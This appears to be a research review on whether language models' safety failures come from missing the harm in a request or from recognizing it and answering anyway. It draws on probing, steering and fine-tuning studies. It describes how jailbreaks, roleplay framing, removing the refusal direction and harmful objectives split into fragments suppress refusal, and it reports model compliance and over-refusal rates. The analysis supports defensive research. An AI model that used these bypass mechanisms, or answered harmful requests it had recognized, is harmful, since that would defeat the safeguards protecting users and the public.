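# Do the safety failures of larger language models come from not recognizing harm or from not acting on it?

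## The claim and the terms in which it is argued

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then train it on good replies and on judgments of which replies are better, which produces an instruct model that follows users' instructions and refuses requests for harmful help. However, an instruct model sometimes answers harmful requests even when asked directly, and it does so more often under a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given kind of jailbreak. Models also sometimes refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

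A model may give a harmful reply because it did not recognize that the request was harmful, or because it did and answered anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, call the two "observationally indistinguishable", since the reply reads the same in both cases. But the first calls for training that widens what the model recognizes as harmful, and the second for training that makes it refuse more reliably when it does recognize harm.

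### The inference

Some researchers hold that as models grow, the second sort of failure becomes the one that matters. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Larger models recognize harm more reliably than smaller ones.
2. Larger models still give harmful replies.
3. So the failures that remain lie in acting on recognition, and training should target that step.

Wedd states the claim most plainly in *When AI Models Know They Shouldn't But Do Anyway*, a self-published preprint. Wedd searched 2,924 reasoning traces (the text that some models write before they reply) from 24 models for words such as "harmful" or "must refuse", and counted how often a model complied after writing one. Such words appeared in 24% of traces from models with under 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count measures a model's size, and in 50 to 65% of traces from larger models. When these words appeared,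 models of every size still complied between 27% and 35% of the time. Wedd concludes that larger models are better at recognizing harm but no more likely to refuse once they have recognized it.

The evidence for that flat rate is weak, because each size group holds only three or four models and the result depends on the denominator. Wedd defines the override rate as compliance divided by compliance plus refusal, but the figures by size use all traces with a detected concern as the denominator, including many that count as neither compliance nor refusal. Under the stated definition, the same counts give 62%, 47%, 32% and 44% from the smallest group to the largest. Another synthesis from the same project, Failure First, puts the rate at 19.5% of safety-aware traces, or about 12.5% after a correction for false positives, and the project's *The Assumption* describes larger models as tending to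 override less.

The first premise has some independent but indirect support. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that abstract concepts form cleanly separable groups inside a model only when its internal vectors contain more than roughly 3,000 numbers. The example was positive versus negative emotion, and harm may or may not behave the same way.

Other work separates recognition from action without relying on model size. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their instruct versions. In all 18 pairs, the later training strengthened the computation that produces refusal, but it did not systematically make harmfulness easier for a probe to detect. They suggest that better safety may require strengthening that computation further. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*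 (2026) reports that models connected to external tools keep much of their information about harmfulness but turn it into refusal less robustly.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The first premise is about harmful requests in general, while the conclusion is about the ones the model answers. A model could recognize 95% of harmful requests and still answer only those it fails to recognize. Two rival views therefore remain possible. One is that the remaining failures are still failures to recognize harm. The other is that some come from not recognizing harm and some from not acting on it, in proportions that depend on the request.

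### How researchers look for recognition

Recognition here means that the model registers a request, or its own output, as harmful. Researchers measure it by training a probe on the model's internal state, asking the model directly, reading its reasoning trace, or having a judge check whether the reply shows awareness of the harm. These methods can give different results for the same request, so the reliability of a claim that a model recognized harm depends on the method used.

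The internal state consists of activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Layers also move information between tokens, so the vector at the end of a request can reflect the whole request. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these vectors. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score, which should be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.

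Such a probe is usually evaluated by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), probes reached 0.946 to 0.976 on safety-trained models and 0.907 to 0.944 on the base models they were built from, so most of the separation existed before safety training. AUROC measures only ranking, so every harmful request could score above every harmless one and still fall below the level at which the model refuses.

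A direction is simpler than a probe. Take the average activation over a set of harmful requests, m₁, and over a set of harmless ones, m₀, and scale the difference to length one:

v = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

For a new request with activation h, the product h · v measures how far h lies toward the harmful side. The direction v depends on which token the activations are taken from. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) took the difference at the last token of the user's request to get a harmfulness direction. They took it again after the fixed formatting tokens that close the user's turn, just before the reply begins, to get a refusal direction, which tracks whether the model will refuse. These names are not standard. Aziz and colleagues extract what they call a harmfulness direction at the final token, which in a prompt with those formatting tokens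 is where Zhao and colleagues extract the refusal direction.

Probes and directions show that information is present, while steering tests whether it has any effect. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + λv, or removes the direction by replacing h with h − (h · v)v. If the model refuses fewer harmful requests after removal, the direction plays some causal part in refusing. When Aziz and colleagues removed their direction at the most effective middle layer, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell to nearly zero in one model and below 15% in two others.

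### Four outcomes and a formula

Crossing recognition with the reply gives four cells.

| | Harmful answer | No harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm recognized** | Execution failure | Informed refusal |
| **Harm not recognized** | Comprehension failure | Blind refusal, or a reply that misses the request |

Several groups have drawn up grids of this kind. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that take images as well as text, uses two independent judges, one for whether a response showed awareness of the specific hazard and one for whether it withheld the help. The second judge is meant to catch blind refusals, which can make a degraded model look safe. In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, Kasu, Lukas and Poppi classify every turn of a conversation by whether the reasoning is safe and whether the output is safe. Their grid is related to the one above but not equivalent,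 because reasoning can be unsafe and still fully aware of the harm.

The lower right cell is the easiest to misread, because a small model can have a low failure rate through incompetence. A judge that looks only for harmful content gives the same label to a refusal, a misunderstanding and an unusable answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes an automated audit of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of these answers, 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% had switched into another language or were otherwise unusable.

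The two failure cells add up to the total:

P(failure) = P(recognized) × P(answer | recognized) + P(unrecognized) × P(answer | unrecognized)

P(answer | recognized) is the probability of a harmful answer given that the model recognized the harm. Suppose a small model recognizes 60% of harmful requests and a large one recognizes 95%, and that both answer 20% of the harmful requests they recognize and 90% of the harmful requests they do not recognize.

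| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Execution failures | 60% × 20% = 12% | 95% × 20% = 19% |
| Comprehension failures | 40% × 90% = 36% | 5% × 90% = 4.5% |
| All failures | 48% | 23.5% |
| Execution failures as a share of all failures | 25% | 81% |

Failures fall by half, while the share that are execution failures more than triples, making them the majority. Execution has not worsened, because each model still answers one in five of the requests it recognizes as harmful. Execution failures rise from 12% to 19% of requests only because more requests are now recognized as harmful.

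The shift still matters for deciding where to direct effort. Perfect recognition would reduce the large model's failures only from 23.5% to 20%, whereas halving the rate at which it answers requests it recognizes as harmful would reduce them to 14%. For the small model, perfect recognition would help more, reducing failures from 48% to 20%, while the same halving would reduce them only to 42%. The recommendation to train the second step can therefore be sound even if larger models are no worse at that step, provided that actual rates resemble these.

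Wedd uses a shorter formula, in which the probability of refusal is the probability of detection times the probability of refusal given detection. This leaves out refusals without recognition. The omission is small in the example, at 4 points for the small model and half a point for the large one, but it may be larger in Wedd's own data. Of the 1,930 traces with no detected concern, 527 ended in compliance and 1,403 in refusals and other outcomes.

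The example also treats P(answer | recognized) as one number, but in practice it seems to vary widely with the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that models identified a harm as wrong and gave guidance anyway in 4% of trafficking cases and 79% of surveillance cases. The same P(answer | recognized) could produce both figures only if models hardly ever identified trafficking as wrong. An average over a test set therefore depends on which subjects the set includes.

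### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the idea that safety training fails for two different reasons, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all models of early 2023. Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and some prompts make those aims conflict, so that the model complies instead of refusing. Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining is much broader than safety training, so the model has abilities in areas that safety training never covered and uses them without restraint.

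Wei and colleagues argued that scale would fix neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalization. Competing objectives stem from what the training rewards. The training objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, included terms that kept the model close to its base version and to ordinary text prediction, so part of the training worked against safety at any model size. Mismatched generalization might even get worse with scale, since safety training must cover each new ability. When requests were written in a text encoding, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were unclear, mostly because it could not read the requests. GPT-4 could read them, and it gave harmful answers to 34%.

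P(answer | unrecognized) may rise with model size, because a model too weak to understand a request cannot answer it. The worked example held this probability at 90% for both models, but an increase would offset part of the gain from better recognition.

The 2023 distinction also differs somewhat from the one between execution and comprehension. Wei and colleagues sorted failures by their origin in training and could observe only the models' outputs. Competing objectives fit execution failures fairly well, because the model may recognize the harm and still be pulled toward answering. Mismatched generalization could produce either kind of failure. On unfamiliar input, a model may have no internal sign of harm, or it may have one that training has not linked to refusal. Requests in languages with little training text illustrate the second possibility. Across three models, Aziz and colleagues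 found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in widely used languages to 43.9% in the rarest group, while the harmfulness score still separated harmful from harmless requests well above chance.

### Three things a model can know

Writers on this subject often say that a model "knew better". The phrase can refer to recognition, which is knowing what is harmful, but it can also refer to knowing what the policy requires or knowing how to do the harm.

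*PolicyAlign* (2026) formally defines a policy as a document in ordinary language that implicitly specifies a set of safe responses to each instruction. Any response outside that set is a violation. A model can state a rule and still break it. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reports that four models all stated an unconditional rule against advice on poisoning animals, yet their scores for consistency with it ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. A more important mismatch for the four cells is that a model may recognize a harm that its training never marked as grounds for refusal. This is one possible explanation for the 79% for surveillance. The grid counts such a reply as an execution failure, though the model may be behaving just as its developers trained it to.

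Knowing how to do the harm is a capability, and developers can withhold it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filtering documents related to biological threats out of the pretraining data, so that the model lacks the dangerous material whether or not it recognizes a request for it. Filtering can also make harm more difficult for the model to recognize. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites findings that a model which saw less of the undesired content can be harder to train to refuse correctly on that subject. Similarly, Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, found that the model refused more selectively when it still knew more of a hazardous field.

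A model can also have the knowledge needed for a harmful answer without producing that answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, set to zero about 0.0005 to 0.001% of a model's parameters, chosen because they supported harmful answers and mattered little for ordinary tasks. Harmful replies under jailbreaks dropped sharply, but the models could still recognize harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests that the knowledge had remained in the models.

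## The view that models recognize harm and fail to act on it

The argument from model size supports this view indirectly. More direct evidence comes from checking whether a model registered the harm in requests that it answered harmfully. On this view, pretraining already teaches a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and safety training mostly adds a separate step that uses this distinction to trigger a refusal. That step is less reliable than the recognition itself. Its unreliability would explain both jailbreaks, in which the model answers a request it recognized as harmful, and over-refusal, in which it refuses a harmless request without having recognized any harm. It would also explain why a small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals while leaving its knowledge of harm in place.

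The simplest test is to ask the model whether a prompt is harmful. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, found that models could detect a jailbreak when asked about it, yet often gave harmful answers when they received the same prompt directly. This looks like a failure to act on recognized harm, but the test compares two different prompts, and only the question about harm tells the model to look for it. A model might recognize harm when told to look for it but not while answering. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring activations during the same run that produces the answer.

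### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao and colleagues made such measurements on Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B, three models from 2023 and 2024. They had noticed that refusal depends on the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. Llama 3 refused 96% of harmful requests with those tokens and 59% without them. At the end of the request, the model had all the information it needed to judge it, but its refusal had not fully formed.

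They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token before the reply. At each position they computed two reference points, the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused (μ_H) and the average for harmless requests that it accepted (μ_S). For any other request with activation h, they calculated

s(h) = cos(h, μ_H) − cos(h, μ_S)

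Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive s means the request lies closer to the refused harmful requests. The model's mistakes are the informative cases, because only then does it refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one.

| The model's mistake | At the end of the request | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
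| Answered a harmful request | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Refused a harmless request | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse it. Just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. This grouping by refusal was already visible in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. These results are averages over each group. When Zhao and colleagues plotted individual requests for Llama 2, many of the harmful requests it had answered scored as harmful, but not all did, so the model may have failed to recognize the harm in some of the requests it answered.

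The harmfulness and refusal directions were also nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests −0.14. Adding either direction to harmless requests could still make a model refuse them. At the most effective layers, Llama 3 refused 94% of harmless requests with the harmfulness direction added and 100% with the refusal direction added. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models base refusal on the harmfulness signal but that the signal is sometimes not enough by itself, as an execution failure would require.

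Both directions can cause refusals, so counting refusals cannot show that they do different things. Zhao and colleagues designed a reply-inversion test to separate them. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which is also a word that can begin a refusal. A direction that makes the model judge the request harmful should therefore change the answer to "Certainly", while one that only makes the model more inclined to refuse should leave it as "No".

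In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed answers from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results for Llama 3 were consistent with these.

The comparison was not perfectly matched, because Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question but applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt. There, the refusal direction can push the model toward "No" directly, which might hide a changed judgment. The researchers used the whole prompt because the refusal direction had almost no effect when applied to the request alone, which itself suggests that this direction does not represent the model's judgment of the request. They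 also had to adjust the wording of the question for each model, since these small models sometimes answered the original request instead.

Harmfulness directions also varied by subject, while refusal directions hardly did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other subjects, compared with 0.89 for the matching refusal direction. Subtracting a direction from the same subject made Qwen2 answer "No" to every harmful request about hate, harassment and violence, but a direction from political campaigning did so for only 32% of them. Recognition may therefore consist of many subject-specific signals that feed into one shared refusal signal. If so, damage to the shared signal would cause failures across many subjects. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe content in one area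 can make it unsafe in others.

Fine-tuning experiments provide direct support for the view. Researchers trained models further on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then began to answer harmful requests that were not in the training set, but their harmfulness scores for those requests stayed almost unchanged, however many examples the training used. The training thus created execution failures without reducing recognition.

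However, much of the refusal signal also survived. After fine-tuning, the model's internal state just before the reply still differed between harmful requests it now accepted and harmless ones. Adding that difference to the model's internal state on harmless requests still made it refuse them at high rates, although the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. The fine-tuned models had therefore kept most of both signals and answered anyway. This still fits an execution failure, but it suggests that the fault may lie in how later computation uses the refusal signal as well as in whether the signal is present.

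The results for jailbreaks were more mixed. For jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes or prompt templates, the refusal score generally fell, while the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Under persuasion-based jailbreaks, the harmfulness score sometimes turned negative, meaning the model represented the request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues therefore claim only that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without reversing the model's judgment of harm.

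### What safety training adds

If safety training mostly builds the step from recognition to refusal, comparing base and instruct models should show it. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base-instruct pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In each layer, they separately measured the two modules that add to the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward module (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own.

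Their probe score measures recognition. For every module in every layer, they trained a linear probe to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only that module's update, then averaged the AUROC over layers. Attention scored higher than the feed-forward modules in all 36 models. Adding the attention updates also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the residual stream, mainly in early layers, while adding the feed-forward updates made almost no difference.

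The refusal-writing score measures how far an update pushes the model toward refusing. It uses a list R of words typical of refusals and a list C of words typical of compliance. Let z_w(h) be the score that word w would receive if the model predicted its next word directly from activation h. The evidence for refusal in h is

E(h) = log Σ_{r in R} exp z_r(h) − log Σ_{c in C} exp z_c(h)

E is the logarithm of the odds of a refusal word against a compliance word. The refusal writing of a module is E after the module's update minus E before it, so a value of 2.3 means that the update multiplied these odds by about ten. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, because a module that pushes toward refusal on every prompt is not responding to harm. The net refusal writing is the sum of these differences over all layers.

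The increase in refusal writing that Weng and colleagues found in all 18 pairs, without a systematic rise in probe scores, was in the feed-forward modules. Net writing by attention rose in only 12 pairs. The feed-forward writing also changed in character:

| Refusal writing by feed-forward modules | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing away from refusal, relative to writing toward it | 0.78 | 0.32 |
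| Writing toward refusal words, relative to matched control words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Share of writing toward refusal that comes from the last quarter of layers (median) | 23.0% | 63.9% |

In the base models, feed-forward modules that pushed away from refusal largely cancelled those that pushed toward it, and the modules favored refusal words only slightly more than other words. After safety training, the push toward refusal was stronger, more specific to refusal words, and concentrated in late layers.

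Base models have not been trained to refuse, so a measure of refusal words should rise once developers train them to do so. The lack of improvement in recognition is more informative, but only to a degree, because the AUROC for recognition was already high and had little room to rise. Training could improve recognition of ambiguous requests without changing the score on plainly harmful ones.

The refusal-writing result does not depend on one hand-picked word list. Weng and colleagues repeated the main measurements on three instruct models with three other sets of words, two of them drawn from the models' own refusals and compliant replies to a separate set of prompts. Including the original lists, this gave 12 combinations of model and word list. The feed-forward modules wrote more refusal after training in all 12, and more than attention did in 11.

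Weng and colleagues also took their measurements at different positions. They gave each instruct model its usual chat formatting and measured it where its answer begins, but measured each base model at the last token of its input. Some of the difference could have come from the formatting. To check this, they gave both models in six pairs the same plain text and measured them at the same token.

| Model pair | Net refusal writing: base | Net refusal writing: instruct | Late-layer share: base | Late-layer share: instruct |
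|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

Refusal writing was stronger after training in all six pairs, though only slightly in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 2. The late-layer share rose in only two pairs. The check therefore supports the claim that training strengthens refusal writing, but the increase from 23.0% to 63.9% seems to depend partly on the chat formatting and on where it was measured.

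Weng and colleagues also tracked both scores through the reasoning traces of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Probes could tell harmful from harmless prompts at every sampled position, though less well in the middle of the trace than at its ends. Refusal writing by the feed-forward modules was weak at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the trace, then jumped to a median of 16.8 at the start of the answer. With reasoning switched off, the median at that point was still 13.9, so strong refusal writing there does not require a reasoning trace.

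On this view, the models register harm throughout their reasoning but commit to refusing only when they begin to answer, so until then nothing ensures that recognizing harm leads to refusal. However, the score may exaggerate this contrast, because all the word lists consist of words that typically open a reply. A model is unlikely to produce "I cannot" in the middle of a reasoning trace, even if it has already written that it will refuse. A low refusal score during reasoning is therefore compatible with an early decision to refuse that the model expressed in other words.

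### Intervening between recognition and refusal

Neither score shows whether recognition influences refusal. To test for a link, Weng and colleagues recorded attention updates from a harmful prompt and inserted them into the model's processing of a matched harmless prompt. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B then refused 39 of 100 harmless prompts instead of 11, and Gemma 4 12B refused 58 instead of 14. When the researchers also reset selected later feed-forward updates to their original values, refusals fell to 14 and 16. Information in the attention updates affected refusal largely through the later feed-forward modules.

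In a separate comparison on three models, resetting feed-forward updates removed between 27% and 83% of the change in evidence for refusal. Resetting attention updates at the same layers removed at most 19% and sometimes increased the change. The type of module mattered more than the choice of layers, since resetting randomly chosen later feed-forward layers in the same models still removed 30% to 84% of the change.

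The link was much weaker in other settings. In Qwen3.5 9B without reasoning, resetting the selected feed-forward updates removed only 19% of the effect in one direction and 11% in the other. With reasoning on, inserting the attention updates barely increased refusals of harmless prompts, which went from 7 to 9 in Qwen3 8B and from 8 to 9 in Gemma 4 12B. The evidence for this path from recognition to refusal therefore comes mostly from models that answer without reasoning first.

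Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied the same step in actual failures, using harmful requests that a model refuses when they are asked plainly but not when they are placed inside a roleplay prompt. The harmful request remains fully visible in the prompt, so the model is less likely to miss the harm. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and measured the difference between the two groups' average activations. They also calculated how much of that difference remained under roleplay. A score of 1 means it kept its full strength along the original direction, and 0 means none of it remained along that direction.

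When roleplay stopped three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from refusing harmful requests, their later layers still kept 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the tokens of the request. At the tokens that introduce the reply, they kept only 0.09 to 0.14 of it, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 when a model refused despite the roleplay.

Two of the three models received a standard system message with the plain requests but not with the roleplay ones, so the two conditions differed in more than the roleplay. Gemma 2 9B had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the missing message is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

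Chowdhury and colleagues then restored the weakened difference at the tokens that introduce the reply, leaving the prompt unchanged. At the most effective settings, the models again refused every request in the tested group. This is close to what the view predicts, since the edit did not change how the models read the request. But the researchers describe the test as exploratory, because they used the same requests to calculate the correction and to test it. Related edits, tested on separate requests, also increased refusal in all four models studied. However, one of these edits raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 87.4 points in Gemma 2 9B. An edit that makes a model refuse almost everything shows that activations at that position control refusal, but not that the edit reconnected refusal to the model's recognition of harm.

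Models that skip some layers for some tokens to save computing time also provide evidence that later computation matters. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) compared Llama 3 8B with two layer-skipping versions of it on adversarial prompts. The full model gave harmful responses to 8.3% of them, and the layer-skipping versions to 41.7% and 31.3%. Li and Harris trained a probe at each layer to test whether skipping had damaged the recognition of harm. By layer 16 of 32, the probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 received a harmful answer even though the probe at layer 20 identified them as harmful.

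They then changed whether the model ran a single later layer while it processed the prompt. In six combinations of prompt and layer, skipping the layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In another, running a layer the model would have skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. In 170 others, the model refused either way. A single later layer can therefore determine whether the model refuses after harm has become readable, but it rarely did in this 8-billion-parameter model.

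It is also unclear whether the probe detected harmfulness or refusal. Li and Harris took activations from the final token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect refusal more than harmfulness. The model did not refuse the 62 prompts, however, which suggests that the probe was not simply detecting an upcoming refusal.

In another of their experiments, it is harder to tell whether the failure was in recognizing harm or in acting on it. When one of the layer-skipping models ran all its layers while reading the prompt, harmful responses fell from 41.7% to 9.6%. When it ran all its layers only while writing the answer, the rate fell to just 36.4%. This fits the idea that a model's refusal is determined before it writes its first word. But the model both recognizes harm and prepares its refusal while processing the prompt, so the restored layers could have helped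 with either.

### The size of the models

All these models are far smaller than the most capable ones. Zhao and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters and warn that their findings may not extend to larger models. Weng and colleagues compared pairs of models with up to 27 billion parameters, but took measurements during reasoning only in models with up to 14 billion.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this group of studies, with one roleplay prompt, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. For the requests that the model refused without the prompt but answered harmfully with it, the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests kept 74% of its strength at the request and 7% at the start of the reply. The smaller models showed a similar pattern. Chowdhury and colleagues did not test whether restoring the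 difference would make this model refuse again.

Researchers who hold this view can reply that small models are a demanding test of it. If recognition improves with size, it should be weakest in small models, yet these models already answer requests that they recognize as harmful. Larger models should then have even fewer comprehension failures. But this reply assumes that larger models are not also better at refusing the requests they recognize as harmful, which none of these experiments tests. The experiments also do not measure what share of all harmful answers are execution failures. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an "existence proof" that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, which is compatible with execution failures being most of a frontier model's remaining failures or only a few of them.

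## The view that failures still come from not understanding the request

Researchers who doubt that execution explains most failures can point out that most of the experiments described so far used requests that state their harm fairly openly. Recognizing such harm takes little understanding, so good results may not carry over to requests whose harm a model has to infer. In real use, a harmful purpose may be scattered across a long document or depend on who is asking and why. On this view, recognition looks solved because the tests make it easy, and many of the remaining failures are comprehension failures. Mismatched generalization would explain them, since models have learned from pretraining to infer unstated purposes, while safety training has mostly covered stated ones.

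### Stated and inferred harm

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, compared stated and inferred harm directly. They gave 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, to 15 models released in 2024 and 2025. In the stated form, the request appeared word for word in the context, while the inferred form used fragments that implied the same objective only in combination. Each request had three inferred versions, which called for different kinds of inference, and every version ended with the same neutral question. They presented this material either alone (0k) or within 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books (16k and 64k).

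Another model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the original request. The safety ratio is the share of answers that scored below 5, which means they did not completely fulfill the request. This standard is lenient because an answer that scores 4 can still contain prohibited content.

The average safety ratio was 100% at 0k, 96% at 16k and 95% at 64k for stated requests, and 56%, 43% and 42% for inferred ones. The table gives the figures by model, with the three inferred versions averaged.

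| Model | Stated, 16k | Stated, 64k | Inferred, 0k | Inferred, 16k | Inferred, 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 100% | 72% | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 100% | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 99% | 100% | 75% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
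| GPT-oss-20b | 100% | 99% | 89% | 67% | 48% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 99% | 58% | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 99% | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 97% | 33% | 27% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96% | 92% | 36% | 22% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 91% | 8% | 19% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 91% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 96% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |

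Most of the gap exists before any book text is added, since it is 44 percentage points at 0k and 53 at both longer lengths. The extra text cut GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio by more than half but hardly changed Claude Haiku 4.5's. Gemini 3 Flash also became much less safe on stated requests, so inference cannot be its only difficulty in long contexts. Fu and colleagues found the same gap when they tested three of the models on all 520 AdvBench requests and two of them on 100 requests from another test set.

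However, the two forms also differ in who supplies the harmful content. The model has to supply it in the stated form, whereas the fragments in the inferred form already contain much of it. The model can then answer largely by reorganizing what it was given, which it may be more willing to do. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that models as recent as GPT-5.2 often produce harmful responses when a user supplies harmful material and asks for an ordinary task such as translation. That material is openly harmful, so part of the gap that Fu and colleagues found may have nothing to do with inference.

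### Inferring an objective and judging it

A model could give a harmful answer to the inferred form without understanding the objective, by understanding it but not registering that it is harmful, or by registering the harm and answering anyway. Only the last of these is an execution failure. Recognition in this test therefore has two parts:

P(recognized) = P(objective inferred) × P(judged harmful | objective inferred)

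A capable model can be very good at inferring the objective and still rarely judge whether it is harmful. The model must combine the fragments to answer the question, but it can do so without judging the result. If safety training has linked that judgment to openly harmful wording, a neutrally worded question may never trigger it.

Fu and colleagues tested whether models could infer the objectives by building harmless ones in the same way. GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash inferred 95% to 100% of these at every length. The position of the fragments in the text also had little effect on GPT-oss-120b's safety. The models therefore seem able to find and combine the fragments. Even if a model had trouble doing so, that should make it look safer, because it could not fulfill an objective it had failed to put together.

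This check does not show whether the models recognized the harm, so Fu and colleagues examined reasoning traces from GPT-oss-20b at 16k, using low, medium and high reasoning effort. They separated unsafe answers in which the model had not recognized the harm from those in which it complied but gave a warning.

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not identified | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
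| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

For this model and this kind of request, unsafe answers came more often from failing to recognize harm than from failing to act on it, at every effort setting. Recognition failures made up 78% of unsafe answers at low effort and a little over half at medium and high effort. Unsafe answers fell by about 70 percentage points between low and high effort, and about 60 of those points came from fewer recognition failures.

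With more reasoning effort, GPT-oss-20b also seems to have acted more often on the harm it recognized. If it recognized the harm every time it answered safely, it recognized harm in 27% of cases at low effort, 78% at medium and 86% at high, and gave unsafe answers to 74%, 23% and 12% of the requests it recognized as harmful. If it gave some safe answers without recognizing the harm, the recognition rates would be lower and the rates of unsafe answers to recognized requests would be higher.

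Traces for a request about exploiting a software flaw illustrate the difference. At low effort, the model went straight to what the answer should contain. At medium effort, it considered the legal and ethical risks but wrongly concluded that its policy allowed the request. Its answer scored 4, which counted as safe because it was below 5. At high effort, it went through the policy at greater length and refused. Because the model considered the risks at medium effort, that case does not look like a failure to see harm.

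A model may represent harm in its activations even if its reasoning trace never mentions it. Weng and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless prompts throughout the reasoning of other models, even when refusal writing was weak. Fu and colleagues did not measure activations. They describe their trace analysis as observational, and it covers only one model, with about 20 billion parameters.

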